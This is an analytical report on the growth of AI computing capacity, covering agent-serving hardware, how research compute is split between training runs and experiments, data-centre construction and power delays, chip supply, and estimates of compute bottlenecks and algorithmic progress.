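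An agent that has worked for an hour has a long record of files, commands and results. The chip has to read stored data about this record from memory for every new token, so memory can limit the number of agents a chip serves long before its peak speed does.

Li's analysis for Epoch AI takes this into account and estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak compute grew 2.6-fold. The Russian technology site iXBT explains the calculation in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). An index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already stored and about 1,000 new ones to process. The score depends on memory size and speed, the links between chips, and arithmetic speed. By this measure one GB300, a Blackwell chip, is equivalent to eight H200s, although its peak speed is only about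 2.5 times as high. Blackwell chips make up half of the world's peak compute and about 73% of its capacity to run agents.

The 90% range for growth is 4.2 to 5.1, but it covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies have bought. The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. The same shortfall on every type of chip would not affect the growth rate, but the growth estimate of 4.6 is too high if software for the newest chips is less mature than software for older ones.

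Growth will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If the next year's sales also add 3.3 times as much as the past year's, the stock will grow about 3.6-fold. The next generation of chips is also a smaller improvement. In Li's model, a chip in Nvidia's coming Vera Rubin system equals about 2.2 GB300s, while a GB300 equals about eight H200s.

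The hardware for running AI agents that do research has therefore improved faster than the hardware for their experiments. The ratio between the two rose by about 1.8 in a year. If labour and experiment compute are complements, some of the extra agent capacity will be of little use unless companies also find more compute for experiments, which has to come from the same chips that run the agents.

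### Final training runs and the rest of research spending

Each AI company has a small part of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power that the company has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at most about a ninth of the world's stock in January 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that Google DeepMind may have had between 1 million and 2.5 million at the end of 2025.

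The best-known breakdown of an AI company's compute is for OpenAI in 2024. Using press reports on investor documents, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. The reported figures were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI spread its research costs over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending for 2024 at $2 billion. The documents dated from September, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

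Only about $500 million of the $5 billion in research and development spending paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Most of this was probably for GPT-4.5. The estimate for GPT-4.5 assumes a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million. With every input at the top of its range, the cost would have been nearly $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

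MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, published their compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs. A run of 10²⁴ operations on H800 chips, for example, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per hour. They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because a company pays for most of a model's development before releasing it.

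| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs account for less than half of the spending at all three companies, despite the large differences in their budgets. How much the shares differ is less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, which is a lower limit because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its reported spending covers only compute services from other firms, not hardware it owns.

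A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can read their papers, train on text from their models, or study how those models behave. Even knowing that something is possible saves it from exploring alternatives. The Tucano 2 team, for instance, needed only one pilot run before adopting Muon. Followers should therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

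The remaining 77 to 90% covers artificial training data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Utilisation is also lower in experiments than in final runs, so shares of spending differ from shares of operations. If final runs took 10% of the money and reached 30% utilisation, while everything else reached 15%, final runs would account for about 18% of the operations.

### Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic

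In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. That would be growth of about 2.7-fold a year from the estimated $6.8 billion in 2024.

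Anthropic can support this growth partly because its revenue has grown even faster. *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (Hindustan Times) reports that the company's compute spending fell from 251% of sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. Other companies' investment in infrastructure is larger still. *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Understanding AI) puts the capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

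Spending and compute can grow at different rates. Heffernan cites an estimate that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fell to match, a fourfold rise in spending over a year would buy about six times as much compute. But AI companies pay more when capacity is scarce. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, customer demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked 12 to 18 months ahead, and the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at significantly higher prices than in its long-term agreements.

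OpenAI and Anthropic have probably increased their share of the world's AI compute, because their spending has grown faster than chip sales. This weakens Davidson's historical argument against compute bottlenecks, which relied on a worldwide count of near-frontier experiments.

Anthropic's share-sale documents also show a shift towards research. Tom's Hardware calculates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $1.20 billion of the company's $2.33 billion compute bill in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion of $8.95 billion a year later. The share spent on these uses rose from about 52% to 66%. Spending on them grew almost fivefold, while total compute spending grew 3.8-fold.

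This category is broader than experiments because it includes final training runs and the copies of Claude that Anthropic's own staff use. Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. Comparing the company with OpenAI is also difficult. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute that serves its models through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI did not before 2026. That compute counts toward Anthropic's total, but the company may not be able to move it to research.

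### From total compute to experiments

Suppose a company uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for experiments. If its total triples but the share for experiments falls to 40%, experiments get 120 units, only twice as many as before. The share could fall because customers need more of the chips, the company plans a larger final training run, or its own agents use more of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

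When total compute triples and the share used for experiments falls from 60% to 40%, experiment compute doubles (3 × 40/60 = 2). It would stay constant if the share fell to 20%, and shrink if the share fell further. The number of experiments also depends on their size.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 units | 300 units |
| Share for experiments | 60% | 40% |
| Experiment compute | 60 units | 120 units |
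| Experiments possible if each uses 0.01 units | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Experiments possible if each uses 1% of total compute | 60 | 40 |

The company can run twice as many experiments as before if small ones are enough, but a third fewer if it has to test ideas at a size that grows with its total compute. Its accounts would show the same doubling of experiment spending in both cases. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute has an elasticity of about 2/3, which implies that this doubling would raise research effort by 59% if labour stayed the same. However, their formula includes only the amount of compute, not the number of experiments run with it.

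Sales and spending records don't show how many experiments were run or how valuable they were. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours. A team could use them to run one test on 5,000 chips for about four days, or 5,000 tests of 100 chip-hours each. A run that crashes costs as much per hour as one that leads to a better training method. If researchers learned to stop hopeless runs early, they could get more results without changing their company's compute bill.

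## Construction and power records: how long new computing capacity takes to arrive

Chips can't run experiments until they sit in a building with power, cooling and a working network. At the largest sites, it often takes two years or more from the decision to invest until researchers can use the chips. Epoch AI tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, and measures them mainly by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Total facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes total facility power is about 1.2 times IT power for big cloud companies such as Amazon and 1.4 times for others.

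### From an empty site to a working cluster

A developer first needs land, permits and electricity. Waits for a grid connection have grown, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centres and their power supplies. Between 2022 and 2024, the time to connect a data centre in Northern Virginia rose from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking connection requests.

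A developer can generate electricity on site instead, but the equipment can take years to arrive. A new gas turbine now takes six years on average to reach a US customer, according to an analyst in Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* gives 18 to 36 months for smaller turbines. The large transformers that raise the voltage of a power plant's output take 24 to 36 months, according to the trade site Clean Power Press.

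Permits can take days or years. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received approval for a 360-megawatt gas plant six days after applying. In New Jersey, the developer of a data centre for Microsoft has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for 400 megawatts of ship engines.

Construction can go ahead during these waits. Cleanview found that the first two Abilene buildings took 12 months to build. Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior, installing racks of chips and connecting the network, or longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. It estimates that an order for tens of thousands of GPUs has typically taken about half a year to arrive. Filling a building with them then takes more time. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, began delivering them in June 2025, and the first building was probably running with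 about 50,000 of them three months later.

Many of these steps overlap, so the slowest one determines when a site can start operating. Power is usually the slowest, since a building takes about a year while a new grid connection or a large turbine can take five or more. Once a site has power, cooling or fitting-out can still delay it. Public records give the date a site starts operating, but the first training run may come later because the company still has to test the cluster.

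### Three large sites

Three of the largest sites were developed in quite different ways. The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| | Colossus 2 (Tennessee) | New Carlisle (Indiana) | Abilene (Texas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | On-site gas turbines and batteries | Grid | On-site gas turbines and grid |
| Land clearing | February 2025 | February 2024 | May 2024 |
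| First capacity | 239 MW, October 2025 | 398 MW, June 2025 | 103 MW, September 2025 |
| Time to first capacity | 8 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| Later capacity | 946 MW, June 2026 | 910 MW, March 2026 | 824 MW, November 2026 |
| Time to later capacity | 16 months | 25 months | 29 months |

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, started Colossus 2 with a warehouse that another developer had finished in 2023, which saved most of the construction time. By early September 2025 it had installed batteries and 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. The gas turbines, at a former power plant just across the Mississippi border, were not yet fully connected. They appeared to be fully connected six weeks later, which is when Epoch AI dates the first cluster of about 110,000 chips, so power was probably the last step. Capacity then stayed the same through the winter while xAI added cooling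 and turbines. It reached 490 megawatts in April 2026 and nearly doubled by mid-June.

The data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs on grid power and is cooled with outside air, so it didn't need large chillers. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that the first seven buildings were running within seven months of September 2024. Epoch AI counts 16 months for the same buildings, starting from February 2024, when it saw land being cleared. Published construction times are therefore hard to compare unless they start from the same event.

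Abilene began quickly and then fell behind. The Information, as cited by Cleanview, reported that the site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Building permits listed March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth buildings. Those buildings and the on-site power plant looked finished from above that month, but a statement from Oracle in late April implied that only the first two buildings were running. Epoch AI then updated its *Changelog*, moving its date for the next two buildings from 1 April to late May and for the last two from July to November. Cleanview reports that the third and fourth buildings were still offline in June. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings.

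Cleanview links these delays to OpenAI's decision to build its own power plants, but the satellite record is consistent with other causes. A new one-gigawatt grid substation was also unfinished in January and looked complete only in July, and the buildings may have needed more work inside.

All three sites missed the dates that Epoch AI forecast in November 2025 for reaching one gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave January 2026 for New Carlisle, February for Colossus 2 and July for Abilene. Later estimates of IT power, converted to facility power by multiplying by 1.2 for Amazon's New Carlisle site and 1.4 for the other two, give dates of about March for New Carlisle, between April and June for Colossus 2, and about November for Abilene. The delays were roughly two to four months. The exact dates are uncertain because Epoch AI expects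 only 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### Gas turbines, grid power and batteries

Colossus 2 had an existing building as well as on-site turbines, so the table may exaggerate how much faster turbines are than the grid. Cleanview points out that New Carlisle, which uses grid power, was the first site to reach a gigawatt, but it had a year's head start and grid capacity was apparently available there. A developer facing a seven-year wait for grid power in Virginia has much more to gain from turbines.

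xAI had shown this in 2024 with its first data centre in Memphis. As Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* recounts, utilities told the company that a connection would take years, so it brought in mobile gas generators and had the site running four months after they arrived. Grid power came later, eventually reaching about 300 megawatts, and xAI removed many of the turbines. Turbines can therefore serve as a bridge until the grid connection is ready.

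On-site power is expensive. Cleanview puts the cost of an ordinary data-centre building, without chips, at $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive gave a figure of $19.2 billion with gas plants included. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity at the two Colossus sites. If a gigawatt elsewhere earned a similar rent, the extra $8 billion to $10 billion would equal six to eight months of income, before running costs. A developer that expects turbines to bring a site online at least a year sooner may reasonably choose to pay for them.

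Air pollution makes turbines harder to permit. Cleanview counted about 59 temporary turbines, totalling 1.3 gigawatts, supplying Colossus 2 in May 2026. Mississippi's environmental agency exempts them from permits for up to a year because they sit on trailers. The civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups dispute this and sued in April. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI responded that its data centres could not currently function without them. The state has approved 41 permanent generators, but opponents have appealed. Fuel supply can also be a problem. In March, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline for a planned 2.45-gigawatt OpenAI site.

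Batteries can't replace either source, because they only store electricity. They can absorb sudden swings in a cluster's demand and cover short interruptions, and because they burn no fuel, they avoid the dispute over air permits. xAI had installed 168 large Tesla batteries at Colossus 1 by May 2025, less than a year after the first generators arrived. It bought $430 million worth from Tesla that year, far less than the roughly $2 billion its parent company, SpaceX, agreed in April 2026 to pay for mobile turbines.

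Later builders will find it harder to copy xAI. Reuters reports that worldwide turbine orders exceed 100 gigawatts, while manufacturers can produce 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. GE Vernova, one of the three dominant manufacturers, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). It has since begun selling production slots for 2032 (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*), and plans to expand its production capacity to 30 gigawatts a year by 2030.

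Some developers are buying used turbines or converted jet engines. In April, Crusoe ordered 13 converted engines with a total capacity of 650 megawatts. An analyst told Reuters that this market has too little spare supply to make up for much of the delay.

### How many chips a gigawatt supports

Announcements usually describe new sites in gigawatts, so estimating their compute requires several assumptions. SpaceX's filing for its share sale gives unusually direct evidence for Colossus 2, listing 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and 220 megawatts of computing power. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the server's power. Epoch AI's figures for the site's IT power are about 14% higher than the server power alone.

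| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total facility power | | 1,000 MW |
| IT power | Facility power is 1.3 times IT power | 769 MW |
| Server power | IT power is 1.14 times server power | 675 MW |
| Number of chips | 2 kW per GB300 | About 340,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 2.5 per GB300 | About 840,000 |

If the announced gigawatt refers to IT power, the same method gives about 440,000 chips, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents. This may be slightly low, because Colossus 2 has at least 440,000 chips on 946 megawatts, or 465,000 per gigawatt, and the first Abilene building has about 485,000 per gigawatt. Cleanview estimates that Colossus 2 has roughly 550,000 chips.

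The amount of compute a data center gets from its power depends heavily on the type of chip. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips and gets about 790,000 H100-equivalents from each gigawatt of IT power, a third less than Colossus 2, so it now has more power than Colossus 2 but less compute.

### What a delay costs

If a company's computing capacity grows by a factor of g each year, a delay of d years leaves it with g^(−d) of the capacity it would otherwise have had. At 2.5-fold annual growth, roughly the recent rate for world chip sales, a three-month delay leaves 80%, a six-month delay 63%, and a one-year delay 40%. At fourfold annual growth, a six-month delay leaves half.

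The effect on research should be smaller, because compute is only one input. With Ho and Whitfill's estimated elasticity of 2/3, 63% of the compute gives about 74% of the research effort if labour and the share of compute used for experiments stay the same.

These figures are calculated as if the whole expansion were late. At Abilene, two pairs of buildings are delayed, and each pair holds about 255,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's April revision put the delay at two months for one pair and four for the other, a loss of about 1.5 million H100-months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total, so the loss is close to one month of all its compute.

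A company can recover some of this by renting chips elsewhere, usually at a higher price. It may also be able to fill a late building with newer chips. But the trade magazine Electrical Contractor notes that new chips sometimes lead developers to rethink a site's design, which can itself cause delay.

### Will longer lead times slow the growth of compute?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute would soon grow more slowly because each larger step takes longer to build. Investors don't know how much AI will earn, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather pay for perhaps ten times as much compute, see how the resulting products sell, and decide on the next step. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. But a new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant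 two to three, and a new chip factory four to five.

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth more than $15 billion, was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer lead times would push the date to about 2035. Epoch AI said this delay might be avoided if investors learned to judge returns before products go on sale, or if developers started on permits before they had the money.

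Construction up to mid-2026 showed little sign of a slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the compute of the largest single site had grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Allowing for errors in the estimates for each site, the range is 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power doubled every ten months. Compute grew faster than power because chips did more calculation per watt. OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for compute in 2026 is almost four times Epoch AI's estimate of $13 billion for 2025.

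The three sites also took no longer than the estimated lead times. Each cost more than $30 billion, and the lead time in the 2025 argument for projects of that size was two to three years. New Carlisle and Abilene took a little over two years, and Colossus 2 took 16 months. However, these times exclude any planning before land clearing, which Epoch AI's estimates include. The expected date for Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, another very large project, has moved earlier. It was late 2029 or 2030 in the 2025 argument, but Epoch AI now projects about 1.7 gigawatts of IT power there at the start of 2028.

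The next year and a half may look more like a slowdown. In June, Epoch AI expected no other site to have meaningfully more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and growth to return to the trend around the end of that year. The planned expansion of Colossus 2 would raise its compute by 64% by February 2027, while the trend implies a 2.3-fold increase over the same period. Growth at a single site is an imperfect test of the argument, which concerned a company's total compute, because a company can also add many smaller sites.

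The more important limitation is that the sites that opened in 2026 reflect decisions from 2024 and 2025, when some kinds of power equipment were easier to get. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a gas turbine at almost five years in 2025, up from two in 2021. In February 2026 it predicted that waits would start to fall by 2027, but by November it put the wait for US deliveries at six years. The lead-time argument may therefore be a better guide to sites that developers are starting now.

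Many planned sites will probably never reach their full size. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed sites above 100 megawatts, and that half of those will reach their planned capacity. It concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in use. The true share could be higher, because that calculation leaves out the power used by sites that open below their planned size. Electrical Contractor cites an April Bloomberg report that between a third and a half of US data centres planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Only 5 of the planned 12 to 16 gigawatts were under construction.

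### Who pays for the construction

Epoch AI estimates that data centres typically cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for chips and other computing hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in data centres and computing equipment reached 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. In June, Epoch AI also projected that capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They invested about $230 billion that quarter. Once their capital spending exceeds that cash, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to cover the difference.

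Another company often pays to build the computing capacity that an AI company uses. Amazon owns the chips that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, and Oracle owns those that OpenAI uses at Abilene. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX for the Colossus sites runs until May 2029. Three years at $1.25 billion a month would come to $45 billion, which is more than the $35.8 billion capital cost of Colossus 2. But either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX bears much of the risk that demand will fall.

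For now, money seems to be a weaker constraint than equipment. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. An executive at the turbine maker Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global that the bottleneck is now supply-chain capacity rather than capital or demand.

### Chip factories, memory and China

The supply of chips also depends on factories that take years to build or upgrade. Most of the equipment for upgrading an existing factory comes from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it. Epoch AI estimates that an upgrade takes about two years in total, including installation and the time needed to bring the share of faulty chips down to an acceptable level. This is much less time than a new factory takes. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made one to two million H100 chips in 2024. Epoch AI expected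 new factories to become necessary once compute investments reached around $300 billion.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Manufacturers join the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity would limit the number of finished chips even if factories made enough processors. Epoch AI's 2025 lead-time estimates leave out memory and packaging, so they may be too short.

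Memory is the main limit on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's compute per unit of memory rises from almost 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total compute in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations also places Huawei far behind, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

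Chip imports could increase China's computing power much faster than new factories could. The Council estimates that if the United States allowed the sale of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has grown more slowly than the big American sites. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building, with 42 megawatts of IT power, opened 20 months later. The site reached 170 megawatts in August 2026, after 34 months. Its buildings have taken about two years each, not much longer than some American ones, but they hold far less compute. Huawei's chips provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the site, well under half the figure for Colossus 2. The site has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute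 but 18% of its power.

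## Statistical estimates of how far progress depends on computing power

How much a late data centre slows research depends on how badly researchers need the compute. Ho and Whitfill based their elasticity of 2/3 on how companies divide their spending, which is weak evidence of what would happen if compute became scarce. Several groups have looked for better evidence in companies' past hiring and spending, or in the record of published models.

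### Do AI companies replace people with compute?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu study how companies reacted to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Its share of companies' budgets should therefore have risen if it can easily replace labour, and fallen if it can't. The equation they estimate is

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant,

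where K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). Labour and compute are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all until 2024. They give 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

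A second version of the model replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. Training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Spending a larger share on something as it gets more expensive usually means it is hard to replace, so this version finds that researchers and experiments are complements. It estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

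| Data used | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. A simulation gives larger standard errors for the two main estimates, 0.66 and 0.42. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but in the last row the first version gives a σ of 0.89, slightly below 1, which would make labour and compute complements. This corresponds to an r of about −0.12. With equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour would then speed up progress about 300 times, a much weaker bottleneck than the second version implies. The 0.89 estimate is also the only one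 in the table within the range Davidson considers likely, which is 0.83 to 1 when expressed as σ.

The data on research compute are the weakest. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data behind the second version can't show how companies behave when that number changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of that regression, so its very close fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

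Denain and Wu's reading of the same OpenAI accounts implies that everything other than final training runs used about nine times as much compute as those runs, not a third as much. An error in this ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if it were the same every year, because it would change only the constant in the equation. But if the ratio shifted between 2014 and 2024, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly so. The staff counts also include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites. Yearly data on companies' actual research compute would do more to settle the question than a better statistical method.

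### How fast do algorithms improve?

The rate of algorithmic progress is another input to the economic models. Newer AI models usually combine better algorithms with more compute, so analysts have to work out how much each contributed.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this by comparing models that share the same algorithms. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a score rises along an S-shaped curve with the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This lets them compare two models that never took the same test, and Epoch AI uses the same approach for the ECI. They then write capability as

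C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

Meta trained several sizes of model in each generation of its Llama family with the same recipe, so the differences within a generation show the effect of compute alone. Across three generations of four models each, k averaged 0.168. Ho and colleagues used this k to calculate b for frontier models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with ln F reduced by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which means dividing the compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

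This result depends heavily on k. A smaller k means that extra compute helps less, so better algorithms must explain more of the improvement and b rises faster. The calculation then divides that rise by the smaller k, which increases the estimated rate of progress further. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a rate of about fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about twentyfold. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

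A simpler method is to choose a level of capability and measure how quickly the least compute needed to reach it falls. This can produce absurd results because there are often only a few models at each level. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that this implies efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, per year.

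*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, averages over many capability levels and estimates catch-up algorithmic progress at 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the forum version objects that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could match them with much less.

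The commenter accepts that followers catch up this quickly, but considers this separate from how fast the best methods improve. Followers can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the smaller model's compute, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency even though the larger model had to be trained first.

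| Estimate | What it tracks | Reduction in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study led by Ho | Pretraining, the main stage of training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI | Followers catching up | 16- to 60-fold | |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

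Even the lowest central estimate may be too high. The 2024 study assumed that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. None of the methods fully captures progress in the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, because companies publish little about the compute they use there.

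Some of the measured progress also comes from better data, not better algorithms. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched it on one set of tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a plausible guess at the breakdown, in which cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8. The three software factors multiply to 100, which is slightly less than a doubling each year. This breakdown shows how algorithms can contribute a fairly small part of a very large total.

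The same post warns that analysts may count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% as a result, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might record this recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement. But an analyst who counts the new chips at 60% utilisation has already included that gain in the growth of computing power.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

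Ho and colleagues assume that k stays the same as algorithms change, because they had too little data to test this. If a new algorithm raises k, its advantage grows with the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for such changes using the experiments behind the Transformer and LSTM comparison that Epoch AI cites.

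Researchers started with a small modern Transformer and changed one component at a time to measure how much compute each improvement had saved. Most gains were less than twofold. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7. Forecasters who multiply separately published improvements may therefore overestimate progress.

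The team then trained each design at a range of sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove falls as C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, where C is training compute. If the old design uses compute C, the new design matches it with an amount proportional to C^(p/q). The saving is therefore proportional to

C^(1 − p/q).

The saving is the same at every size if the exponents p and q are equal, and it grows without limit if q is larger. For example, if p is 70% of q, each tenfold increase in compute doubles the saving.

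Transformers had a larger exponent than LSTMs, which is why their advantage grew with compute. The main improvements made to transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent, so they save roughly the same proportion of compute at any size.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into bigger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in work known as Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The two recipes give similar results at the model sizes Kaplan's team tested but diverge for larger models.

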